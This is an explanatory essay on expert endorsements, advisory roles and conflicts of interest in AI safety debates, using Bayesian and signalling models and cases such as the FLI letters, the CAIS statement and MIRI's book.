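# Expert endorsements and advisory roles in AI alignment, and the conflicts of interest they create

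## What endorsers and advisers do, and what a conflict of interest is

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Much of the debate about alignment concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and evidence about the risks of existing systems arrives slowly. Legislators and journalists who have to take a position can therefore seldom check the technical claims, so they look at who endorses them instead.

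Organisations in the field therefore ask well-known people for endorsements and advice. In an endorsement, a named person publicly supports a statement, organisation, product or book. An adviser gives an organisation advice but does not run it. The two roles overlap because many visitors to an organisation's website will read an adviser's name there as an endorsement, whether or not the adviser meant it as one.

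### From a signature to a vote

A signatory spends a few minutes adding their name to a public statement that someone else wrote. People who sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 attack on the AI company Anthropic, enter their name, email address, title and affiliation, then confirm by email. After that, they can ask to be taken off the list, but they have no control over the text or what the organisers do with it.

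Signing an open letter does not entail agreeing with all of it, though readers tend to assume that it does. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports the views of early signatories of an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. For a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Few respondents had signed because they agreed with all or even most of the letter, and almost none had much hope of a pause. They wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Because the 37 replies were self-selected, they cannot be used to estimate what share of the letter's 50,000 signatories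 felt this way.

Writing a quotation for a book jacket takes somewhat more work. The publisher or author sends a manuscript, and the endorser replies with a sentence or two of praise but has no say in the book's contents. A buyer will probably assume that the endorser read the whole book and agrees with its argument, although someone can call a book important without saying that its conclusion is true.

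Membership of an advisory board lasts longer, and outsiders easily misread it because the title contains the word "board". *Advisory Board v. Board of Directors*, a law firm's article on the Nonprofit Law Blog, explains the difference. Every US nonprofit corporation must have a board of directors to govern it. An advisory board is a committee that the directors create for advice or as an honour. Its members have no vote in the organisation's decisions and do not owe it a director's legal duties. Under California law, a person without the authority to act as a member of the governing body is not a director, whatever their title. Some advisory boards attend every directors' meeting, but an organisation that wants its advisers mainly for prestige may expect little of them. The law firm says the public is likely to see members of either board as "walking billboards".

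Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns on AI policy, lists the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Stuart Russell among its advisers. ARI says on its *Board of Advisors* page that advisers have no official authority in its decisions and that their presence does not imply that ARI agrees with all their opinions. Readers are more likely to wonder whether the advisers agree with ARI, but on this the group says only that its leadership takes responsibility for its policy positions. Some organisations also have affiliates, whose ties are looser than those of advisers. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, lists four affiliates who work at Google DeepMind on its *Team* page, but none of its four directors works there, so a reader who mistook affiliates for directors would overestimate Google DeepMind's role in governing GovAI.

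An individual adviser counsels a company, an official or a project leader directly, for pay, for shares or for nothing. They have no vote either, but an adviser whom a chief executive calls before every hard decision has more influence than many advisory boards. Outsiders may not know that the arrangement exists, and if they do, they have to guess whether the adviser attends weekly meetings or is only listed on a website.

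Contributors lend their expertise to a particular piece of work, for example by drafting a chapter or writing test questions. Their influence can vary widely within a single project. More than 100 experts took part in the report by Bengio and colleagues. A writing team of over 30 had full discretion over the text, while an advisory panel, with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed a draft, and the writers took up reviewers' comments where they saw fit. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups, or even those of the chair. A reader who sees the long list of names could easily miss this and assume that everyone listed agrees with the report.

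Only directors govern the organisation. They vote, must act with care and in what they believe to be the organisation's best interest, and can face personal liability. The board as a whole is in control, but a single director has much less control than the public tends to assume, because the other members can outvote them. The duty of loyalty also makes a director a poor source of independent praise for the organisation.

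### Primary and secondary interests

The clearest account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009). The institute was then the health arm of the US National Academies, and the report was partly a response to cases of doctors and researchers who had failed to report large payments from drug companies. Its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement or actions on a primary interest.

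The primary interest is the purpose of the professional role, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or sound research for a scientist. For an expert who speaks publicly about AI, the nearest equivalent is an honest judgement of the question. The secondary interest is what the person stands to gain or lose apart from that duty. The committee counts professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends, family, students or colleagues as secondary interests, and it regards most such interests as legitimate within limits. Policies focus on money because officials can count and compare it, but the committee states that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other interests.

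Five kinds matter for AI alignment. The people in these examples are invented.

- Pay or shares: a computer scientist owns part of a start-up that sells safety tests, and a senator asks her whether the law should make AI companies buy such tests.
- Career: a doctoral student hopes to join an AI company next summer, and a friend asks him to sign a letter that condemns it.
- Funding dependence, which is reliance on a donor, employer or customer whose displeasure would be costly: the head of a small institute gets two-thirds of her budget from one foundation, and a newspaper wants her opinion of that foundation's flagship project.
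- Friendship or family: a professor reviews a company's safety plan, which his wife helped to write.
- Prior public commitment: an author has predicted for ten years that a certain training method will fail, and now chairs the panel that judges whether it has.

Prior commitment is not on the committee's list, though it is similar to the desire for recognition. A person who has staked their reputation on an answer has something to lose if it is wrong, even if no money is involved.

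None of these five people has done anything wrong. A conflict of interest is a fact about a person's situation, and exists whether or not it affects the person's judgement. A referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict before the match starts, and still has it if every decision is correct. When a payment does distort a judgement, the committee treats that as a separate offence, such as scientific misconduct or a kickback. It also objects to policies that contrast "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that there is no conflict until somebody has misbehaved.

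People accused of a conflict of interest often answer that money would never sway them, or that critics should judge their work and not their finances. The National Academies committee replies to the first that outsiders cannot reliably read motives, and that a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. It replies to the second that many people who depend on a professional's judgement cannot assess the work, and that those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. The second reply applies more strongly to AI alignment than to most of medicine, because the events in dispute may lie years ahead. But the committee's reasoning also limits critics, because if a conflict does not prove bias, discovering that a signatory owns shares does not refute anything in the statement they signed.

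The committee also judges how serious a conflict is by weighing how likely undue influence is and how much harm could follow. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship and the person's freedom to decide. The harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects and whether anyone independent reviews it. A seat on a company's scientific advisory board, for instance, worries the committee more than a single speaking fee, because it ties the expert to the company over time. A person who advises a dozen organisations may also have too little time for any of them, a separate problem that the committee calls a conflict of commitment.

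### Four remedies

According to the National Academies' *Policies on Conflict of Interest*, US federal policy for government employees relies on disclosure, disqualification and divestiture. Disqualification includes recusal from a single decision. Institutions also use exclusion, barring people from certain roles while they hold certain interests.

Disclosure means telling the audience, or the institution, about a secondary interest. It takes little effort, and the other remedies depend on it because nobody can manage a tie they do not know about, but it leaves the tie in place. The Institute of Medicine committee found that patients and research participants often lack the knowledge to judge what they have been told, and may have no good alternative if it worries them. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected more sharply in its *Presentation to the IOM Committee on Conflict of Interest*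 that disclosure "transfers responsibility to the consumer of the information", who must work out what an author's $50,000 stake in a drug company means. Disclosure is also inconsistent. In one set of articles on heart stents that the National Academies committee cites, 75 authors declared at least one company tie somewhere, but only two of them declared it in every article they wrote, though some of the journals may not have asked.

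Recusal means staying out of a particular decision because of a secondary interest. It suits a director, who can leave the room before a vote, though it does little to limit the director's influence through earlier conversations or through colleagues who know what the director wants. It suits advisers and signatories less well, because an adviser has no vote to give up and a signatory can recuse themselves only by not signing.

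Divestment means giving up a financial stake to end a conflict of interest. A person can sell shares quickly if a market exists for them, but cannot divest from friendships, career hopes or years of published predictions. Selling the shares also does not undo any influence they had on advice the person gave while still an owner.

Exclusion keeps the person out of the role altogether. It is the most thorough remedy, but it also loses the most knowledge, which is a serious drawback in any field where the people who understand a system best are often those who built it. Medicine has used exclusion sparingly. *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that federal health-research rules did not categorically prohibit any type of financial interest when a task force took up the question in the early 2000s. The 2009 committee allowed that a scientist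 with a patent on a discovery might help design its first human trial if safety required their skill. The committee's model procedure has institutions decide whether a conflict must be eliminated before they try to manage it, but in the committee's experience institutions often leave elimination until last.

### The organisations

The same few organizations recur in disputes over AI endorsements. Three of them are frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

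- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit under the researcher Dan Hendrycks, does safety research, trains researchers and campaigns for safety standards, as it explains in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark chairs, is a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival and the author of the 2023 pause letter.
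- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with Nate Soares as its president.
- OpenAI is the frontier AI company that makes ChatGPT.
- Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes Claude, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised more than $81 billion, as reported by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.
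- xAI is the frontier AI company that Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models.
- Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress and builds tests of what models can do.
- Gray Swan is a start-up that tests AI systems for security weaknesses.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use theory to work out what a careful audience should conclude from an expert's endorsement or advisory role, but the answer is only as good as their assumptions about why experts agree to take part. Public records, such as company filings and lists of signatories, show that a tie existed and sometimes what it was worth, but seldom whether it changed anyone's mind. Journalists and participants provide that kind of detail in case reports, but these mostly cover affairs that went wrong and lack a comparable case without the tie.

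Written rules are easy to find, but they show what an institution requires, which may differ from what it enforces. The National Academies committee found no peer-reviewed studies on the monitoring or enforcement of disclosure requirements. Other studies compare the judgements of people with and without ties, but selection makes their results hard to interpret. For example, company-sponsored trials reach conclusions favourable to the company's product more often than other trials do, but the Institute of Medicine committee points out that companies may simply pay for the trials they expect to succeed.

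Experiments avoid selection bias by randomly assigning people to see a disclosure or not. Most come from medicine and psychology, and many use hypothetical choices in which participants have nothing at stake. Experiments are also better suited to studying audiences than experts, because researchers cannot randomly assign scientists to own shares in a company for years.

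## What each side gains, and what the audience can infer

When an expert endorses or advises an organisation, the organisation can use a respected name. The expert may get money in return, but often gets information, influence or attention instead.

### What the organisation gains and risks

In 2025 MIRI promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which its president Nate Soares and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Many people who see the title will wonder whether the authors are cranks. MIRI's post *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* lists praise from the geneticist George Church, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials. On the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter on the post wrote that "credible endorsements from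 well-known non-cranks" are among the quickest ways to settle that question. Another thought that people usually ignore book-jacket praise, but that it helps more when the title is so stark.

*Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited endorsements from Bernanke and others to reassure readers who feared that nobody would take such a book seriously. By the end of the year, MIRI (2025) told donors that the book was a New York Times bestseller and that its staff had held many conversations with policymakers. It also offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations with money from a grant. Nobody can say how much of this MIRI owed to the endorsements, because the book's authors were also making many public appearances in the same months.

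Recruiting endorsers takes staff time and can affect what an organisation is willing to say. *Book Review*, an essay about the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a split among people who worry about AI. Incrementalists prefer a moderate tone because it keeps relations open with universities, industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious wording. MIRI chose to be blunt and lost some endorsements as a result. Many members of the US executive and legislative branches, and their staff, declined to comment on the book publicly, often after praising it in private.

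An organisation can also lose the credibility it gained from an expert's support. An adviser's resignation in protest may attract more attention than their appointment did, and a scandal about an endorser gives opponents an easy way to attack the cause.

### What the expert gains and risks

Besides pay or shares, an expert may receive computing power or free use of AI models, which researchers would otherwise have to buy. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, lists a gift of ChatGPT and Codex access from OpenAI on its *Financial Transparency* page and values it at $120,000.

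Access to a company's internal information can be worth even more, because it is not for sale. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, accepts no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of the free model access they provide. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. An adviser with such access may be able to change what a company does, which will matter more than a fee to someone who fears a catastrophe.

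Access may also help with fundraising. In an August 2026 notice on its *Updates* page, METR reported about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes risk assessments and tests of monitoring systems. Much of that work would be difficult without the companies' cooperation.

In return, the expert accepts limits on what they can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with AI companies and its funding as well as technical material. METR could state its main conclusions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence was redacted, so readers at least know that they must take much of the assessment on trust.

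The expert's reputation is at risk too. If a company conceals a serious accident, reporters will ask what its advisers knew, even if the company told them nothing. A signatory can reply that they supported one text on one day, but an adviser whose name has been on the company's website for three years will find it harder to distance themselves. Because each side can damage the other, each also has a reason to defend the other when trouble starts. Publicly vouching for a company therefore gives an adviser a prior commitment, in addition to any other secondary interests they have.

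### What one signature is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. A listener starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, applies the rule to a layperson who hears experts disagree and cannot judge their arguments directly.

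Suppose a listener thinks an AI system has a 30% chance of being dangerous, then learns that an expert has signed a statement saying that it is dangerous. The table shows invented probabilities for three kinds of expert.

| Expert | Signs if the claim is true | Signs if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake in the answer | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 56% |
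| Gains by signing | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Loses by signing | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 81% |

In 1,000 imaginary cases, the claim is true in 300 and false in 700. The expert with no stake signs in 180 of the true cases and 140 of the false ones, so the claim is true in 56% of the 320 signed cases. The expert who gains by signing does so in 180 true cases and 350 false ones, so the claim is true in 34% of the 530 signed cases. The expert who loses by signing does so in only 90 true cases and 21 false ones, so the claim is true in 81% of the 111 signed cases.

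An expert who gains by signing may be honest and well informed, but their signature is weak evidence because they would quite likely have signed anyway. It still raises the listener's belief slightly, from 30% to 34%. At least on these figures, critics are mistaken to treat a conflict of interest as a reason to believe the opposite of what the expert says.

Real audiences appear to reason roughly this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that a newspaper's endorsement of a Democratic candidate for US president had less influence if the paper leaned left than if it was neutral or leaned right, and the reverse was true for Republicans. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows* (2008), expected endorsements shifted less than 1% of voter preference, while surprising ones shifted up to 3%. However, voters knew their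 newspaper's political leaning, and an AI expert's interests are much harder to identify. A company that supports a costly safety law, for example, seems to be arguing against its own interest, unless it expects the law to hurt smaller rivals more.

The audience also has to decide which claim an endorsement supports. Bernanke called MIRI's book a clear and compelling account of the risks and recommended it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that current AI development would lead to human extinction, but that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His praise is good evidence that the book is worth reading, but very little evidence for its claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

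### What a hundred signatures are worth

The value of a list of 100 expert endorsements depends on how many people the organisers asked. For experts with no stake (the first row of the table), each signature triples the odds that the claim is true. Each refusal halves them, because such an expert declines with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. If 100 of 200 people signed, the list is powerful evidence for the claim, but if 100 of 10,000 signed, it is overwhelming evidence against it, since even a false claim should have attracted about 2,000 signatures. Organisers publish the names and not the refusals, so readers can't tell which kind of list they are seeing.

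Refusals are less informative in practice, because people decline for reasons unrelated to the claim. They may be busy, dislike the wording, or fear the consequences of speaking publicly, like the officials who praised MIRI's book privately. When anyone can sign a statement online, it is also unclear who counts as having refused.

Some economic models describe people who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes these from models of unverifiable advice. Organisers of a statement are in much the same position, since anyone can check the names but only the organisers know how many people they approached. In the simplest of these models, the audience assumes the worst about any figure the sender withholds, so every sender with a respectable figure publishes it. Few readers of open letters ask how many people refused,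 so organisers have little reason to tell them.

Even a complete record of requests and refusals would not justify multiplying the odds by three for every name, because that treats the signatories as independent witnesses. Goldman shows why with two experts. The likelihood ratio for both together is the ratio for the first multiplied by a second ratio. This second ratio is the probability that the second expert endorses the claim, given that the first does, if the claim is true, divided by the same probability if it is false. A blind follower always agrees, so both probabilities are one, the ratio is one, and the follower adds no evidence. Someone who agrees with the first expert only 80% of the time also adds none if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false.

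Now suppose the second expert checks the argument. Once the first has signed, the second signs with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The second signature then doubles the odds that the claim is true, raising the listener's belief from 56% to 72%. A fully independent second expert's signature would raise it to 79%. Goldman thinks some dependence is extremely common, because people in the same field often learn from the same third person. If 100 signatories formed their view by reading one influential paper, their signatures give the listener evidence closer to one independent opinion than to 100.

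The philosopher Zach Barnett argues that if a listener could have predicted with certainty that two experts, or twenty, would agree, their shared opinion is no stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them alone. MIRI's list included people such as Max Tegmark, who had warned about advanced AI for years, and Bernanke, whose support surprised MIRI. By Barnett's reasoning, Bernanke's endorsement should count for more. But he is an economist, and an endorser who cannot judge the technical argument might have been just as impressed by a false one.

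In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's conclusion is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt the principle is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If many good judges of character and competence decide to trust the same researcher, that is some evidence that the researcher deserves that trust, even if none of them has checked the research.

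### Advice from someone with a stake

Advisers can say much more than the yes or no of a signature, and those with a stake can shade their answers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much information still reaches the listener. In its model, a sender knows a fact that a receiver does not, and the receiver must act on whatever the sender chooses to report. The sender wants a somewhat different action from the one best for the receiver. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the sender faces no direct penalty for any message, true or false.

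Suppose a computer scientist owns part of a company that sells safety tests, and an official asks her how strict a new testing law should be on a scale from 0 to 100. She knows the right answer but would like the law to be 20 points stricter. If the official believed whatever number she gave, she would add 20 to the right answer, and if the official subtracted 20 to correct for that, she would add 40. No precise number she gives can be credible, because she would always add 20 more than the official subtracts.

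Some information can still get through. Suppose every level is initially equally likely to be right, and each person's loss grows with the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one they want. The computer scientist can then credibly say "low" when the right level is below 10 and "high" when it is above. The official chooses 5, the middle of the lower range, if she says "low", and 55 if she says "high". The computer scientist has no reason to lie. If the right level is exactly 10, she wants 30, which is equally far from 5 and 55, so she prefers 5 when the right level is below 10 and 55 when it is above.

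With a bias of 5 points, three messages can be credible, with boundaries at about 13 and 47. With a bias of 25 points or more, the official learns nothing. In *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wolitzky (2024) says the main lesson of the paper is that the two sides can communicate more when their preferences are closer. Disclosure does not solve the problem, because the official in this example already knows the adviser's exact bias. That knowledge protects the official from being fooled but does not reveal the precise answer.

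Biased advice can be more informative when it covers more than one thing. Wolitzky describes a model by the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to buy one, but doesn't care which. The seller cannot credibly say that both are excellent, but has no reason to lie about which is better. If the seller names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the buyer is better off too. Similarly, an adviser who wants a company to look safe might still be trusted to say which of its two models needs more testing. Asking several advisers with different interests can also help, although some of the strongest results depend on the person being advised being able to punish all of them when they disagree.

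### Signals that cost something

A claim becomes more convincing when making it requires a sacrifice, but only if the sacrifice is larger for people whose claim is false. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with employers who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. Able workers are worth 2 to the employer and the others are worth 1. Education does not affect productivity in this example, but each unit costs less able workers 1 and able workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker who studied would net 2 minus 1.5, or 0.5, so he does better by taking the wage of 1. An able worker who studies nets 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, so he does better by studying. The employer can then tell them apart by their education.

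If education were equally hard for both groups, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. Signing an open letter usually has this weakness, because it is about as easy for someone who only wants to be on the list as for someone who is deeply worried.

Resigning from an AI company and giving up unsold shares can show that someone is sincere, though not that they are right. Spence counts psychological burdens as well as money, and staying is more painful for someone who believes the company is endangering the public than for a colleague who merely wants attention. A larger sacrifice is not necessarily stronger evidence of sincerity. In Spence's example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units perfectly separates able workers from less able ones, and raising it within that range only makes the able workers worse off.

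Reputation can replace an upfront cost. Spence notes that people who expect to be in a market repeatedly have a reason to report accurately, because others will remember. Reputation works less well for predictions about future AI systems, since an expert may benefit from an endorsement years before anyone finds out whether it was justified.

### Access against independence

An adviser with inside access usually knows more than an outsider, but also has more to lose by offending the organisation. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety measures are adequate. An outsider who has read only public documents has a 60% chance of calling them adequate if they are, and a 40% chance if they are not. The outsider's approval would raise the listener's estimate to 39%. If an unbiased insider with full access had a 90% chance of approving adequate measures and a 10% chance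 of approving inadequate ones, the insider's approval would raise the estimate to 79%.

Now suppose the insider's ties lead them to approve in 20% of cases regardless of what they have seen. Their approval then raises the listener's belief to 58%, still much more than the outsider's does. If the share of such cases is 60%, the two approvals have the same effect. Above 60%, the listener learns more from the outsider, even though the outsider knows less.

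If the tie only ever pushes an insider towards approval, it can't be the reason the insider criticises the company, so the criticism is as informative as it would be from an unbiased insider. It cuts the listener's belief from 30% to under 5%, however strong the bias. This would not hold for an insider who criticises to look independent.

Dependence on access did not prevent METR from publishing criticism of Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

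METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report* that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw without public notice and was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot know what a reviewer without such relationships to protect would have added.

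Refusing company money removes only part of the dependence. In a fundraising post, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes acknowledged that the organisation was not immune from conflicting incentives and gave free model access as an example. She also mentioned donations from individual employees of AI companies, which METR accepted within limits at the time but no longer takes from employees of frontier AI companies. She added that METR has to compete for staff with those companies, whose pay is soaring, so independence costs money that donors have to supply.

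There is also an argument for AI companies and governments to make a conflicted expert an adviser and not a director. Deimen and Szalay (2017) model an expert who chooses what to investigate. If the expert also makes the decision, they learn only what serves their own aims. If they have to persuade someone else, they know that the listener will discount self-serving advice, so under some conditions they gather information that is equally useful to both. Under those conditions, the decision-maker does better by taking advice than by delegating.

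### How large is the bias?

All of these results depend on numbers that nobody has measured for AI experts. If the expert who gains by signing would sign a false statement with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, their signature raises the listener's belief to 46% instead of 34%. The insider in the last example could be far more useful than an outsider or less useful, depending on how often loyalty overrides their judgement. The models also assume that the listener knows how biased the expert is, and most assume that the expert knows the truth, but experts in AI alignment are often unsure.

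Goldman adds that a bias can affect a whole field. Researchers who compete with other fields for funding may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders, and a listener will not notice this by comparing members of the field with each other. Such a bias could affect both alignment researchers who depend on concern about AI and company scientists who depend on AI sales.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse, but on the day anyone can look up and see whether the prediction was right. An expert who has often been right on predictions that listeners can check has earned some trust on questions that they can't. Laypeople can judge AI experts this way on forecasts of what models will be able to do by a certain date. It is much harder to judge them on the claim that a future system will escape human control,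 because by the time anyone can check that claim, the advice will be of little use.

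## How public statements on AI risk gathered their signatures

The wording of a public statement strongly affects who signs it. Since 2015, organisers have asked for more safety research, a six-month pause, a ban on superintelligence and, most recently, US government help in preparing for a slowdown. Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed statements that called for no immediate action by their companies, but not those that would have stopped their work. Either self-interest or an honest belief that a pause or ban is bad policy could explain this pattern.

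### The 2015 letter and Elon Musk's $10 million

FLI published its first open letter on AI in January 2015, days after bringing researchers and company founders together at a conference in Puerto Rico. The signatories called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not ask anyone to stop any work. A longer document set out the questions they wanted people to study. Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the three founders of DeepMind signed, along with many academic computer scientists.

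On 15 January, FLI announced that Musk was giving it $10 million for a research programme of the kind the letter recommended. Musk, now the main donor, had also signed the letter and already sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. In July, FLI divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. One grant went to Stuart Russell, who had signed the letter and helped to write the research agenda.

FLI publicised both the gift and the grants, but someone who read the list of signatories in January could not have known which of them would later receive money. This conflict of interest is also hard to avoid, because the people best qualified to say that a field needs research are usually the people who would do it.

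### The pause letter and its false names

In March 2023, FLI asked for much more, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a page on a question-and-answer site, notes that nobody adopted the suggestion. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

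For a short time, Sam Altman of OpenAI appeared to have signed the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter. FLI collected names through an online form and published some before verifying them. Pranksters entered the names of Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter. FLI removed the false names and held back new ones until it could check them. By then journalists were writing about the fakes, which gave critics an easy reason to doubt the genuine signatures.

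Organisers can prevent most fake signatures by asking each person to confirm by email, as the organisers of the November 2026 statement on Anthropic did. But an email from a private address is weak evidence of who sent it, so someone has to contact well-known signatories directly. Organisers seldom have time for this in the week when a letter is in the news.

Musk signed the letter as the head of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. On 9 March, about two weeks before FLI published it, he had also registered a new AI company in Nevada, which became xAI. An identity check would not have revealed this problem, and newspapers did not report the filing until mid-April.

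A pause could have helped the new company. It would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, and xAI had no system yet, so Musk could have hired researchers, bought chips and trained a first model while OpenAI waited. But Musk had warned about AI in public since 2014, long before he had a competitor to OpenAI to protect, and he may have seen little chance that anyone would pause. The timing does not establish his motive, but readers needed to know about it, and the list of signatories did not include it.

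Musk's ties to the organiser also drew attention. The European Union's transparency register named the Musk Foundation as FLI's main funder. But the largest gift in FLI's history had come from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it cryptocurrency worth more than $660 million in 2021.

### One sentence that company heads could sign

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

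CAIS gives two reasons for keeping its statement so short. A brief statement was meant to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks of AI. It was also meant to create common knowledge, so that people who shared the worry would know that others did too. A researcher who fears a catastrophe may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would find the idea ridiculous. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals would have diluted the message.

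The sentence contains no proposal, date or probability, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% can sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 90%. A company head can sign it without changing anything. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did the heads of two smaller companies, Inflection AI and Stability AI. In its report on the statement, Time noted that Altman had called for global regulation of AI while pushing back against the rules the European Union was proposing.

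Telling the public that one's own product belongs in the same category as nuclear war is an unusual way to market it and invites regulatory scrutiny, so it would be a mistake to dismiss these signatures as free advertising. But the same words can make a product sound powerful, and signing had no measurable downside for the companies.

Some signatories came from outside AI research. The Center for AI Safety sorts its signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", and the second group includes a former president of Estonia, an Apollo astronaut and the musician Grimes. The labels are a rough guide to expertise, since Altman is listed among the notable figures and a director of marketing science at Meta is listed among the scientists.

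Each signatory's entry gives a name, a post and an institution. For many signatories this is enough to identify the main interest. The chief executive of Anthropic, for example, clearly has a stake in AI. Some people with two roles list both. Adam D'Angelo appears as the head of Quora and a board member of OpenAI, and Samuel Bowman and Roger Grosse each appear with a university and Anthropic.

Other entries leave out the role that matters most. Scott Aaronson is listed only as a professor at the University of Texas, although he was on leave at OpenAI, as he had written on his blog. Jaan Tallinn is listed as a co-founder of Skype and Dustin Moskovitz as the head of the software company Asana. Both had invested in Anthropic in 2021, in a funding round that Tallinn led. Moskovitz was also the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given CAIS about $5 million in 2022. Open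 Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, also signed, as did his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei.

None of these people kept their ties secret, and a reader could have found them all in an afternoon, but it is less clear what to conclude from them. An investor in Anthropic might lose money if fear of extinction led to strict laws, or make money if that fear sent customers to the company with the best reputation for safety. In a forum discussion titled *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn explains part of his reasoning. He gives away more when his net worth is higher, and he thinks his giving is needed more if AI progresses quickly, so shares in AI companies pay out when he most wants the money. On that view the shares are a hedge that serves the cause, but they are still a secondary interest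 because they would also make him richer.

Affiliations also go out of date. The CAIS list gives Anca Dragan and Dawn Song as computer science professors at Berkeley, but by July 2026 they were vice-presidents at Google and Meta, respectively. Even an honest and complete list would miss some career interests, because signatories in 2023 could not disclose jobs they did not yet have. Two signatories are listed as co-founders of xAI, which Musk did not announce until July 2023, so CAIS did keep adding or editing entries for a while.

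### Endorsements for a blunt book

In 2025, MIRI sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* without softening the book's claim. The title leaves endorsers much less room for interpretation than the CAIS sentence does. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote when he announced the endorsements that he had expected few people to praise a book with such a title in public, even among those who took the danger seriously. The response made him think he had underestimated them.

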